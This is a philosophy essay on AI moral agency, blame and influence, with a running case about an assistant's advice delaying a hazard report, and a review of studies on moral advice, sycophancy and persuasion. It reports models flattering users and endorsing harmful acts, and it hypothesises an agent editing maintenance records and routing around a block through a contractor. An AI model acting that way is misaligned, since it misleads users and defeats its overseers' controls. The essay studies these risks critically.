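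Véliz focuses on sentience because she thinks something could be conscious without it. Such a being might see colours, hear music and be aware of its own thoughts, but never feel anything as good or bad. Suppose it moves when a woman tells it that it is standing on her foot and hurting her. On Véliz's view, the being isn't a moral agent, and it is doubtful whether her pain was its reason for moving. Anyone who thinks it did move for her sake will struggle to explain why a zombie couldn't do the same, since seeing colours and hearing music are irrelevant to acting for someone's sake. Someone who agrees with Véliz should say that the being lacks concern for the woman, since it is already conscious.

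This suggests that the third premise is more plausible as a claim about caring than about knowledge. A zombie might know everything about the woman's foot and still not care that it was standing on it. Véliz, who writes that "entities that do not feel cannot value", follows David Hume, who thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act morally without some feeling.

### Whether algorithms feel nothing

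Véliz admits that she can't prove the fourth premise, but she says that she can't prove that rocks feel nothing either, so anyone who thinks algorithms have feelings needs to provide evidence. She suspects that feeling requires a body, because a racing heart and sweating are part of what fear is like. In 2021 she could also point out that algorithms resembled people only in some of their tasks. Assistants now resemble people in many more ways, at least in writing, but this resemblance is weak evidence that they feel anything, as are their self-reports.

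As of late 2026, it remains an open question whether a moral agent must be conscious or open to blame. There is no accepted test for consciousness in a machine, and theories of consciousness disagree about which machines could have it. Some philosophers therefore look for standards of moral agency that don't depend on whether a machine is conscious. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, proposes that an AI system has an ethics of its own if it can work out moral principles for itself, intend to follow them, and revise them when they conflict. Lu thinks that current LLMs don't meet this standard because they can't work out which principles to follow, and leaves open whether full moral responsibility also requires consciousness.

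### What consciousness is supposed to contribute

Semler imagines philosophers helping engineers to build a robot that is a moral agent, without making it phenomenally conscious. Phenomenal consciousness is what it is like to have an experience, such as the way pain hurts. The robot could still have access consciousness, meaning that information is available to its memory and reasoning. Similarly, a philosophical zombie, which lacks phenomenal consciousness, would register the heat of a stove and pull its hand away without feeling pain. Semler then considers what phenomenal consciousness is supposed to contribute to moral agency, and whether the robot could manage without it.

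Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn claimed in 1992 that intentionality requires a being to experience its mental states. If so, the robot couldn't have beliefs or intentions, and couldn't act. But people have beliefs even in dreamless sleep, and Semler argues that desires don't have to feel like anything either. In one of her examples, Thea wants a marker to write on a whiteboard, and she may feel no longing for the marker or for her further aim of sharing what she knows. Thea is conscious, though, so the example can't rule out the objection that her unfelt states count as desires only because they belong to a mind in which some things do feel good or bad.

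Himma thinks that deliberation also requires consciousness, and Véliz says that an agent can respond to a reason only if it can feel moved by that reason. Semler describes a man who can take a quick path home and injure a bystander, or a slower path and injure nobody. He has to notice the bystander, treat the injury as a reason against the quick path, and change his route. A robot could apparently do all of this without feeling anything. Feelings help people notice quickly what matters, but they also mislead. Ruth's affection for Martin made her want to wait, and if she had assessed the situation more coldly, she might have gone to the safety office.

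Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that robots can't make moral judgements, because nobody can reduce morality to a set of rules, and they suggest that such judgements may also require experience. Véliz similarly worries that a programmer who tells a robot never to make anyone cry will have to add an exception for vaccinating children, and later more for cases nobody foresaw. Semler answers that this problem comes from programming by rules, not from a lack of consciousness. LLMs support her answer, because they learn from examples and don't need a separate rule about vaccinations. Training has a similar weakness, since it rewards replies that raters approve of, and raters can approve of bad advice. But giving a model feelings wouldn't obviously solve this, since people who want approval also give bad advice to get it.

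Raffaele Rodogno argues that only someone with moral emotions can fully grasp what "morally wrong" means. He compares a person without them to a blind woman with a device that identifies the colour of anything she touches. She can make most of the inferences that sighted people make about colour, but he thinks she can't grasp the connections between colours and moods, because these depend on what the colours look like. Semler replies that she could learn that blue makes people feel calm, and why, and that it would be too strict to say she has no concept of red. Similarly, a robot could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. It would lack only the knowledge of what pain feels like, and Semler thinks it would still know enough to recognise its obligations.

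Knowing that an act is wrong is different from understanding why. On Alison Hills's account, which Semler uses, someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation, give one in their own words, and draw the right conclusion in similar cases. None of these abilities seems to require feeling.

These replies are convincing if consciousness is supposed to supply knowledge, but less so if it is supposed to supply concern. Semler says that a robot could want other people to do well, and might even be less selfish than we are, since it would get no pleasure from satisfying its own desires. That is true if a desire is whatever disposes a system to act in a certain way. But if wanting something means minding whether it happens, as Véliz thinks, the robot only behaves as if it wanted people to do well. Semler doesn't claim to have settled the matter, and acknowledges that nothing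 we know of has moral understanding without consciousness. She says her opponents must now explain what feeling adds. That is a fair demand where knowledge is concerned, and Véliz's best answer is that feeling adds concern.

### Companies and the people in them

Companies may already be moral agents without being conscious. According to Christian List and Philip Pettit, a group can be blameworthy if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge its options, and controls which one it takes. One argument for treating the group itself as the agent is that it can reach a conclusion none of its members accepts.

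Suppose the warehouse company has three directors, who will dismiss Martin only if he knew about the danger, had enough training and was under no pressure from his manager.

| | Knew the danger | Had enough training | Was under no pressure | Should be dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second director | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | Yes | No |
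| Majority on each point | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by the company's rule |

If the directors vote on each point and then apply the rule, the company dismisses Martin, although every director thinks it shouldn't. The decision seems to be the company's in a way that it isn't any director's. If the company can be blamed for it and feels nothing, then a moral agent doesn't have to be conscious.

An obvious reply is that the directors are conscious, and Collins develops it in *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights*. She observes that if groups meet List and Pettit's conditions, complex machines do too. People can interpret a machine's behaviour as showing understanding, just as they can a group's, and its internal workings can produce judgements. But she thinks machines clearly aren't blameworthy, so she adds a condition that they fail. She calls it moral self-awareness, the capacity for a felt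 awareness that one is doing, has done or will do wrong.

A company can have this awareness through its members. Suppose the warehouse's safety manager, doing her job and taking the company's point of view, feels that "we did wrong". The feeling occurs in her, but Collins attributes the awareness to the company, because it depends on her role and on the company's beliefs and aims. The manager might not feel this as a private person.

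Collins's account explains how we could blame the company but not its software. However, she assumes that machines aren't blameworthy, and someone who doubted this could use the same comparison to argue that they can be. Oddly, her account also implies that if the company gradually replaced its directors and staff with AI agents that made the same decisions, it would stop being blameworthy when the last person who could feel remorse on its behalf left. Collins might accept this, because reproaching the company would then hurt nobody.

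Semler avoids relying on companies because all of them contain conscious people. Companies may show that a moral agent doesn't need a single mind of its own, but not that one could exist without any feeling. The feelings of the people who made an assistant also don't count as the assistant's. An engineer who felt remorse about the advice to Ruth could feel it as a private person or on behalf of the company that employs her, but she isn't part of the assistant as she is part of the company.

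### Resentment

Something could understand right and wrong perfectly and still not be an appropriate target of blame, because blaming involves more than judging that someone did wrong. Collins takes blame to be a set of what P. F. Strawson called reactive attitudes, such as resentment and indignation. We feel these attitudes in response to the good or ill will people show one another, so we resent deliberate harm more than accidents.

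Strawson contrasted these attitudes with an objective attitude, in which we see a person as someone to manage, treat or train. If Ruth learned that a colleague had shouted at her because of a brain tumour, she would probably stop resenting him and help him see a doctor. Engineers who notice that a model recommends delay too often take an objective attitude to it when they look for the cause and change the model.

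*A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* (Tok, Powell and Guellaï, 2026) examined 36 studies of what leads people to see machines as moral agents, and treated blaming a machine as one possible sign that people see it that way. Human-like behaviour and cultural context were among the factors that encouraged this view. We should therefore expect some people to blame an assistant that writes like a considerate friend. Their blame doesn't show that the assistant deserves it, since people also get angry at objects that can't deserve blame, such as printers.

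Véliz thinks that algorithms can't deserve resentment, because they feel neither ill will nor contempt. But people also resent indifference, which requires no particular feeling. Arpaly, whom Véliz quotes on this point, describes a lack of good will as responding too little to moral reasons, which includes being indifferent to morally relevant facts. If an assistant registered that a cleaner was working beside the valve and gave this no weight, it would be indifferent in Arpaly's sense, provided it could respond to moral reasons at all. Véliz would say that it couldn't, because it has no feelings, but that is what her argument was supposed to show.

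### Punishing what cannot suffer

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed what we would normally call a war crime. He considers its programmers, the officer who ordered its use and the machine itself. In a passage quoted by Collins, he argues against blaming the machine. To hold someone responsible is to treat them as a suitable target for blame, and therefore for punishment, and on the most plausible accounts punishment has to make its target suffer. We can damage a machine, but we can hardly imagine it suffering as a result. The wider objection to such weapons is that there may be nobody we could fairly punish for the harm they do, which Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, calls the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

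Véliz agrees about punishment, arguing that locking a robot in a cell would be "mere staging" because losing freedom can punish only something that values it.

Guilty people who escape punishment and a hermit who might enjoy solitary confinement are not counterexamples to Sparrow's view, because we can easily imagine other things that would make them suffer. A murderer who takes a drug that permanently removes his capacity to suffer is a harder case. Nobody could then punish him in Sparrow's sense, but he would still be to blame for the murder. Sparrow could reply that the murderer only had to be capable of suffering when he killed. But the punishment would come later, so it is unclear why the capacity to suffer would matter to blame.

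Some punishments also seem to work without suffering. A court fines a company to set back its aims. If an AI agent had aims of its own, a court could set them back by taking away its computing time. Sparrow would presumably reply that this isn't punishment unless the agent minds. He may be right, but his reply depends on what counts as harm, and people who think that frustrating an unfelt desire can harm its owner will reject it.

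### Remorse and retraining

Collins also mentions several recent accounts that connect blame to feeling more directly. They hold that one purpose of blame is to make the wrongdoer feel remorse. David Shoemaker argues that we can blame only people we could forgive, and that we can forgive only people capable of sincere remorse.

Suppose the cleaner is angry with Ruth, and Ruth feels remorse. Ruth will probably take safety more seriously, even with ladders and forklifts that the cleaner never mentioned. She may apologise and offer to help with the medical bills. The cleaner can see that Ruth now understands what her delay risked, and may be able to forgive her.

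Blaming the assistant achieves much less. If Ruth tells it about the accident, it will probably apologise and say that she should have gone straight to the safety office. But her reproach doesn't change the model's weights, so another employee may receive the same bad advice that afternoon. To make a lasting change, the developers would have to retrain the model, perhaps on thousands of examples in which the assistant responds well by asking who works near the hazard. Unlike Ruth's remorse, retraining could improve the advice to every user at once.

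Anger only helps this process by giving the developers information, and a calm report of the accident would give them just as much. The developers could also use the same method to make the advice worse. Remorse changes what Ruth does because she sees that she was wrong, whereas retraining can change what a model does whether or not it recognises any reason for the change.

A future system might respond in a way closer to remorse. Suppose it had a lasting memory, read the accident report, worked out that its advice had ignored the people near the valve, and so became more careful about other hazards. It might also offer to help the cleaner claim compensation. Semler describes a similar zombie that knows it did wrong, can explain why, and offers to compensate its victim. She sees no clear reason why its lack of feeling should stop us from holding it responsible.

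Blaming such a system would serve a purpose, since a reproach could change its behaviour by giving it a reason. The cleaner might still want it to feel bad, but recognising the wrong and acting on that recognition seem more important, because Ruth's remorse would be worth little to the cleaner if Ruth kept ignoring forged safety records.

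## How a system can shape outcomes without being a moral agent

Whether or not Ruth's assistant could deserve blame, its reply kept her from writing to the safety office for four days. To say how much difference the reply made, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened if she had had no assistant to ask, or if the assistant had given a different answer.

Let $Y(a)$ be what someone decides when a system gives answer $a$, and let $Y(\varnothing)$ be what she decides when there is no system to consult. The system influenced her decision if

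$$Y(a) \ne Y(\varnothing) \quad \text{or} \quad Y(a) \ne Y(b)$$

where $b$ is another answer it might have given. This is instrumental influence. It depends on the system's place in how people reach decisions, whatever mental states the system has or lacks.

The two comparisons can give different results. Suppose that without the assistant Ruth would have phoned her sister, who would also have told her to wait. Removing the assistant would then have changed nothing, but a different answer from it would still have sent Ruth to the safety office. A warehouse deciding whether to let its staff use assistants needs to compare what happens with and without them, while a developer deciding how an assistant should answer needs to compare the effects of different answers.

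A system is instrumentally central if so many decisions pass through it that changing it would change many outcomes. A dull safety manual could meet this definition if every cold store follows it, but a brilliant adviser with no clients could not.

### From output to outcome

A system can influence a person's decision by selecting what they know about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* gives the example of search engines, which influence what people see by ordering the results. An assistant often leaves out more, because it gives one answer instead of a page of links. The reply to Ruth discussed her friendship with Martin but left out the people working near the valve.

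Verbeek (2006), in *Materializing Morality*, calls this kind of influence mediation. Technologies amplify some aspects of the world and reduce others. An infrared picture of a tree loses most of what the naked eye sees but shows whether the tree is healthy. His more serious example is ultrasound, which makes it easy to measure the thickness of a fetus's neck, an indication of the risk of Down's syndrome. Parents who have the scan start to see the pregnancy in terms of health and preventable disease, and may face a decision they would not have faced without it, even though the scanner hasn't recommended anything.

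A system can also frame the options. In "Artefacts Without Agency" (2009), Christian Illies and Anthonie Meijers argued that we should look at how an artefact changes a person's action scheme, the set of actions open to her in a situation, each more or less attractive. Peterson and Spahn explain in "Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?" (2010) that a mobile phone adds an action, since people can now ring their relatives from remote places. A speed bump adds no action but makes driving fast less attractive. In "How artefacts influence our actions", Pols tries to account for both effects in a single framework, and considers changes in what people are likely to do more morally salient than changes in what they can do.

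Before Ruth asked for advice, she was choosing between reporting Martin and keeping quiet. The assistant influenced her choice in three ways. It suggested a private talk with a deadline as another option, described that option so that it seemed kind and responsible, and recommended it. Without the recommendation, she might have thought of the private talk herself and rejected it.

The influence of drafting is less obvious. If Ruth had asked for help with a message to Martin, the assistant might have written "I'm sure there's a good explanation", and Martin would have understood that she wasn't going to press him. Sending a finished draft is also easier than starting another message to the safety office. Verbeek distinguishes a traffic sign, which slows drivers through its meaning, from a speed bump, which slows them through its physical effect on their cars. Advice works like the sign, since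 it has no effect on someone who can't read it. A draft beside a "send" button works partly like the bump, because sending it takes less effort than doing something else.

Finally, a system can carry out the act. If the system in the case is an AI agent with access to the maintenance records, it might mark the valve as tested and cancel the next inspection. In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that the practical standing of any model's output depends entirely on what people make of it, and that only people can be accountable for it. He thinks more powerful models raise the stakes without changing this. His account fits advice, which does nothing until somebody accepts it, better than it fits the cancelled inspection. Fenoglio can say that the cancellation has no standing as a justified decision until people assess it, but the valve will go untested in the meantime.

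### Moral importance without moral agency

Much of the older debate assumed that computers must either be moral agents or have no moral importance in themselves. Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, rejects that choice. She takes five conditions for action from the traditional account of moral agency:

1. The agent has an internal state made up of beliefs, desires and an intending to act.
2. The agent does something outwardly.
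3. The internal state causes the outward behaviour.
4. The behaviour has an effect.
5. The effect falls on someone it can help or harm.

Johnson thinks computers can meet all of these except the first. A computer's internal states can cause it to send a signal that turns off a patient's life support. But she denies that a computer could have an intending to act, even if we described some of its states as mental. She gives the example of two men, John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires about a woman called Mary. John shoots her, but Jack doesn't. The difference is that John formed an intending to act, which came from his freedom.

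Johnson admits that this freedom is somewhat mysterious. Fischer and Ravizza hold that responsibility requires only the right kind of response to reasons, and anyone who agrees with them can reject her argument against machine agency. Her positive claim does not depend on that argument. She counts computer systems as moral entities because designers build them to respond to inputs in particular ways and users put them to work for particular purposes. She therefore says we should evaluate the designer, the system and the user together.

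Johnson's example is a landmine that kills a child many years after a battle. Neither the designer nor the soldiers intended that death, and the mine exploded without any further action by them. The explosion still differs from a rockfall, because people built the mine to explode under enough weight and put it in that field. Johnson applies the same reasoning to a program that plants worms in vulnerable computers and learns which methods work best. Its designer and user may no longer know exactly what it does, but she thinks this shows only that they took a risk. She adds that the program still learns as it was programmed to learn. That is less true of a language model, because training can give it tendencies that nobody chose, but those tendencies make deploying it riskier.

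Luciano Floridi, who defended "mind-less morality" with Sanders in 2004, later applied a similar idea to language models. *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (Floridi, 2023) argues that these models can act successfully without understanding anything. He contrasts them with a sea wave, which affects what it hits but cannot learn to improve its effect, as a language model can through training. *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, the Moritz College of Law's announcement of one of his lectures, describes his view that AI systems shape outcomes without understanding or intention.

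A system can produce effective advice without being a moral agent, and this is enough to explain the influence of large language models. The explanation doesn't need Floridi's claim that these models understand nothing. That claim goes further than the evidence about their internal representations allows, and the blunders he cites come from early 2023. Floridi also uses "agency" in a sense that doesn't imply moral agency. Brey avoids this ambiguity by using the term "moral factor" for anything with moral implications in a network of people and things, as an alternative to calling artefacts moral agents.

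### Why care need not wait

These accounts support an argument that doesn't depend on what goes on inside a system:

1. A system's effects on people depend on its outputs and its causal position, meaning who receives the outputs, what they would otherwise have done, and how far they act on them.
2. How much care people should take over a system depends at least partly on the effects they can expect it to have.
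3. People can estimate those effects without knowing whether the system is a moral agent.

People can therefore have strong reasons to be careful with a system before anyone knows whether it is a moral agent, and they would still have those reasons if it turned out not to be one.

The second premise includes the words "at least partly" because there can be other reasons for care. For example, if an assistant were a moral patient, people might owe it something even if it had no effect on anyone.

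The third premise is the easiest to doubt. A moral agent with a conscience would presumably give different advice from a system without one, so moral agency seems to make a difference to the effects. It does, but only by changing what the system outputs or how people respond. Let $H$ be harm to users or bystanders, $O$ everything the system outputs, $U$ how people respond, and $M$ whether the system is a moral agent. Then

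$$P(H \mid O, U, M) = P(H \mid O, U)$$

Once we know what the assistant told people and what they did in response, learning that it was a moral agent wouldn't change our estimate of how many cleaners were hurt. It might help us predict the assistant's advice in untested situations, but testing more situations would also help, and we can do that without settling whether the assistant is a moral agent.

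### Are tools neutral?

People who say that guns don't kill people usually mean that a tool is neutral and only its user acts. Peterson and Spahn distinguish two versions of this view. In both, artefacts are never moral agents and never morally responsible for their effects. The strong version adds that artefacts never affect the moral evaluation of an action, while the weak version allows that they sometimes do.

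They reject the strong version using the example of a terrorist who presses a button on a suitcase, intending to kill ten million people. Ten million people die if the suitcase contains an atomic bomb, but nothing happens if somebody has removed it. His intention and movement are the same in both cases, but anyone who thinks consequences matter at all must evaluate the two acts differently, depending on whether the bomb is there.

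Peterson and Spahn accept the weak version and use it against both accounts that inspired much of this debate. Verbeek holds that technologies "actively" shape what people do and even have a kind of intentionality. Peterson and Spahn reply that a man-made path through an Alpine valley also guides where people walk, and nobody should conclude that the path has intentions. They are right about the path, but Verbeek's observations about scanners and speed bumps don't depend on calling artefacts active, and Peterson and Spahn agree that artefacts have an enormous influence on people's lives.

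Peterson and Spahn object to how Illies and Meijers treat unused options. Suppose engineers invent a clean source of energy that we know nobody will ever use. Illies and Meijers seem committed to saying that the invention has improved the situation, because it has added a good action to the set of available actions. Peterson and Spahn find this implausible and argue that only actions, not sets of actions, can be morally right or wrong. In *Action Schemes*, Selinger, Aguilar and Whyte (2011) also find an inconsistency in the account, though they suggest how to avoid it. The energy objection does not apply to instrumental influence, since an option has no such influence if it makes no difference to what anybody decides.

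Peterson and Spahn also point out that storms and new volcanic islands change what a sailor can do, just as a faster boat does. If influence on people's options were all that mattered, artefacts would deserve no special attention. But artefacts differ from natural objects, as Johnson's comparison shows, because people made them and could have made them differently. A developer, for example, can change how an assistant answers questions about safety hazards.

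The defensible version of the neutrality objection therefore doesn't undermine the argument for care. The objection also seems odd when applied to advice. A carpenter's purpose explains where he drives a nail, and the hammer contributes only force. Ruth's purpose explains why she asked for help but not why she was told to wait, since she asked because she didn't know what to do. Another assistant could have answered the same well-intentioned question by sending her to the safety office. Perhaps only Ruth acted, but we can't explain what she did without mentioning the reply.

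### Does manipulation need an intention?

Some kinds of influence are worse than others, even when their effects are the same size. Verbeek accepts that designing technology to steer people raises its own moral questions, and mentions Orwell's Big Brother, but he thinks some steering is acceptable. A speed bump steers drivers openly, since they can see it and know what it is for. People usually object to manipulation because it bypasses a person's judgement, for instance through flattery, guilt or false urgency.

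Suppose the assistant had begun its reply, "You're obviously a loyal friend, and loyal friends give people a chance." Ruth's loyalty has nothing to do with whether the valve works. If a colleague of Martin's had said this to keep her quiet, we would call it manipulation. It is less clear whether the assistant's reply would be manipulation if the assistant had no intention of keeping her quiet, or no intentions at all.

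One answer is that manipulation may require intent, as lying does. The sentence about loyalty would then be manipulative only if someone meant it to influence her in this way. The other answer defines manipulation by how the influence works, regardless of its origin. That definition seems too broad, because a misprint in a safety manual could frighten a reader into a foolish decision, and it would be strange to say the misprint had manipulated him.

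An effect can be neither intended nor accidental. Some orchids have flowers that resemble female bees, and male bees try to mate with them and carry off their pollen. The orchids don't intend this, but they have kept that shape because it fools bees. Training can do something similar to a language model. If the people who rated its replies preferred flattering ones, training would have made flattery more likely because of its effect on people. The misprint is different because its effect on readers was not the reason it got into the manual.

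We can therefore test for manipulation without a theory of the model's mind, by asking whether a feature of the replies would still be there if it had never influenced anyone. If it wouldn't, and it influences people by bypassing their judgement, the influence is manipulative in the way that matters to Ruth. She has the same reason to want it gone as if somebody had planned it. Calling the assistant a manipulator is a further claim, which probably does require an intention in the ordinary sense of the word. The developers are in a different position, since they may not have intended the flattery at first but can learn about it and decide whether to keep it.

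### A million decisions

An example with invented figures shows how a small influence on each decision can add up. Suppose that people face 1,000,000 decisions in a year about whether to report a hazard at work. In 10% of cases they consult the same model, and its advice changes what they do in 5% of those cases:

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.10 \times 0.05 = 5{,}000$$

So the model changes 5,000 decisions, some perhaps for the better and some for the worse. The other 95 per cent of those who asked did what they would have done anyway, so most users could truthfully say that the model hadn't influenced them.

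Now suppose the same 100,000 people had consulted human advisers instead, 1,000 of them with 100 clients each. Every adviser leans one way or the other. Compared with balanced advice, one might recommend delay 10 percentage points too often, and another 10 points too seldom. Let the leanings average zero across all possible advisers, with a spread (standard deviation) $\sigma$ of 10 points. If the $n$ advisers are independent, the spread of their average leaning is

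$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{10}{\sqrt{1000}} \approx 0.3 \text{ points}$$

Most of the leanings cancel each other out, but a single model's leaning has nothing to offset it. If that leaning comes from the same range of possibilities, it is typically 10 points, and it reaches all 100,000 people.

Human advisers are seldom fully independent, because they go to the same colleges and read the same guidance. If $\rho$ is the correlation between any two advisers' leanings, the spread of the average becomes

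$$\sigma \sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

With a correlation of 0.25, this is about 5 points, and adding more advisers would hardly reduce it. The last column of the table assumes that 5% of people would decide differently if the recommendation were reversed.

| Who advises 100,000 people | Typical overall leaning | Net recommendations changed | Net decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent advisers | 0.3 points | About 320 | About 16 |
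| 1,000 advisers with a correlation of 0.25 | 5 points | About 5,000 | About 250 |
| One model | 10 points | 10,000 | 500 |

Several competing models might resemble the middle row if their developers trained them on similar text. Randomness in a model's replies doesn't help much either. A model with a 60% chance of recommending delay gives different answers to different people, but over 100,000 conversations the share of people advised to delay will almost certainly be within one percentage point of 60%.

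The table counts net changes, so it understates the harm the human advisers do. A client whose adviser leans heavily towards delay gets bad advice even if another client's adviser leans the other way. On these assumptions, the expected number of people who receive skewed advice is the same for the thousand advisers as for the one model, but the model skews everyone's advice in the same direction.

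This shared leaning matters when the decisions combine. If hazard reports fell everywhere at once, inspectors might conclude that workplaces had become safer. A second opinion also protects Ruth less against bad advice, since the colleague who gives it may have got it from the same model. But if the developers notice the leaning, they can correct it for all 100,000 people at once, whereas correcting a thousand advisers would take years. Only experiments can show whether real models shift as many as 5% of the decisions people bring to them.

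### When there is no agent to object

People might naturally worry less about a system if it turned out not to be a moral agent. It couldn't be malicious or greedy, or take pleasure in getting Martin into trouble. Many of the worst things people suffer are done deliberately by moral agents.

But moral agents can also refuse. Imagine an industry group that wants fewer hazards reported. To change what a thousand human advisers say, it would have to persuade or bribe many of them, and any one of them might be ashamed and tell a newspaper. To change what one model says, it might only have to persuade the company that runs it to add a sentence to the standing instructions. Training can make a model refuse some instructions, but the people who control the training can usually undo this. Dai recommends treating AI as the outcome of political processes, in which people with conflicting aims compete,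 instead of as an agent. This suits a model that influences so many decisions, because whoever sets its leaning gains considerable power over people who may never learn there was anything to contest. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, warn that calling such a model "agentic" can also draw attention away from the company behind it.

Without a moral agent, there is also nobody to notice what the user didn't mention. A human adviser who heard Ruth's question might have kept thinking about the valve and rung her the next morning. The assistant replied and then did nothing until somebody wrote to it again. Its considerate tone may have made this worse, since people reasonably relax with an adviser who seems to care about them.

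Agency would still matter. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, argues that AI systems with agency create distinctive forms of risk. One plausible reason is that a system with goals can look for another way to reach them when the first is blocked. A speed bump has no further effect on traffic once a council removes it. But if the warehouse stops an AI agent from editing the maintenance records, and the agent's goal is to have no overdue tests, it might ask a contractor to edit them instead. People would then have to consider the agent's goal to predict its future effects, because its current role in the warehouse's decisions would be a poor guide.

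That requires goals, which an intentional system could have even if it fell far short of moral agency. A moral agent could also refuse to have the records altered because someone might be hurt, and it could be partly to blame if it went ahead.

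## Measured effects of language models on human decisions

Ideally, we would know what Ruth and people like her would have decided without an assistant. Nobody can observe that for a single person, so researchers usually compare groups of people who received different replies. The outcomes they measure range from a rating on a slider to the amount of money people give away.

### Moral advice

In an early experiment, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) showed people advice from ChatGPT on dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others, and people's judgements moved towards the advice. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) object that few people ever face such a dilemma, and that the participants read a fixed text instead of talking to a model. The experiment also did not establish why people changed their minds.

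Ruth may defer to the assistant and wait because it recommended waiting, or she may weigh its reasons and wait because she agrees that Martin's hard year counts in his favour. Someone who weighs reasons can reject a recommendation that rests on bad ones, and may learn something useful for the next case. When people defer, any leanings the model has carry over into their decisions. Weighing reasons isn't complete protection, though, because Ruth can't weigh the danger to the cleaner if neither she nor the assistant has thought of it.

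Landes and colleagues gave 189 people in the UK six everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns it would sell for $300 online. Participants read four sentences of advice for either the selfish or the generous option, then marked on a 100-point scale what the person should do. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that a philosopher with a PhD had written it. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read generous advice. The supposed source made no significant difference.

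Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI, but this had no detectable effect on how much the advice influenced them. In a 2025 study by Dillion and colleagues, however, people rated a model's moral advice as more moral, thoughtful and correct than an expert's. Perceived moral expertise seems to be a poor guide to how much an adviser will influence people.

The second experiment tested this more directly. In it, 490 people answered a dilemma, then asked their own questions of a chatbot called AdviceAI, which was really GPT-4o. In half of the conditions, the researchers had instructed it to give useless advice. It told one participant, whose teammates weren't doing their share, to try daily interpretive dance and keep at least three kinds of potted plant. Everyone then saw advice on the original dilemma and answered it again. Selfish advice moved people about 18 points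 towards the selfish option, whether AdviceAI's earlier advice had been sensible or useless. Generous advice had a smaller effect. The researchers used only two dilemmas, chosen because the advice on them had worked in the first experiment, so effects on other dilemmas may well be smaller.

In the third experiment, 663 people received selfish advice with good reasons, no reasons or ridiculous reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and resent a low price. Advice without reasons moved answers about 7 points towards the selfish option. Adding good reasons had no significant further effect. Ridiculous reasons moved answers 7 points the other way. The researchers hadn't predicted this result and advise caution about it.

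Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a recommendation as long as nothing in it looks obviously wrong. The results fit this conclusion, but people who read only "sell it for more" could also easily have supplied the reason themselves, since everybody knows why an extra $100 is worth having. A better test would be a dilemma in which the best reasons were hard to think of, like Ruth's, where the decisive fact was who worked near the valve.

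Most participants in the third experiment said the advice hadn't affected their answer. Surveys that ask users whether an assistant influences them may therefore miss much of its influence.

### Assistants that take the user's side

Researchers call a model sycophantic if it agrees with users or flatters them too much. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models do this and how it affects people.

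Researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. On average, the models approved of what users had done, or planned to do, 49% more often than people did. One set of questions consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where users describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all of them, but the models sided with the poster in 51%. The Decoder describes a post by someone who had left rubbish hanging on a tree because the park had no bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

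When the models clearly took a side on statements describing harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, they endorsed 47% of the statements. A typical model clearly took a side in only about 1,400 of 6,560 replies, so it explicitly approved of roughly a tenth of the harmful actions.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum's verdict against them. In the third, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it for eight turns with a model that had been set up either to take their side or not to. Afterwards, participants rated on 7-point scales how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

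| | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, first experiment | +2.07 points | −1.34 points |
| Imagined quarrel, second experiment | +1.55 points | −1.04 points |
| Real quarrel, live chat | +1.03 points | −0.49 points |

The table gives the difference between people whose model took their side and people whose model didn't. The effects were smaller for real quarrels, as we would expect when people know the history and have feelings about the other person. Neither making the reply warm or machine-like nor telling people that a human had written it significantly affected either outcome, so labelling replies as AI-generated would probably do little to protect users.

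In the 2025 preprint of this paper, Cheng and colleagues also compare what the replies said. The sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, just as the reply to Ruth ignored the cleaner. This difference could explain why users became less willing to apologise, though the analysis was exploratory.

Participants also rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again, so training on such ratings would favour sycophancy.

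Every group received a reply, so the results might mean that flattery made people less willing to apologise, that criticism made them more willing, or both. If criticism contributed to the difference, the less flattering model improved some people's judgement. In the live chats, nobody independently established who had been at fault, so some people who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The researchers measured intentions and did not report whether anyone went on to apologise.

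### Persuasion on purpose

The models in those studies were asked for advice, but a campaign or a charity can also instruct a model to change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people trying to do the same.

In the main experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. Participants weren't told whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics. The researchers instructed the AI persuaders, which included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, to rely on information. The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The best performers could win up to £1,000.

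| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
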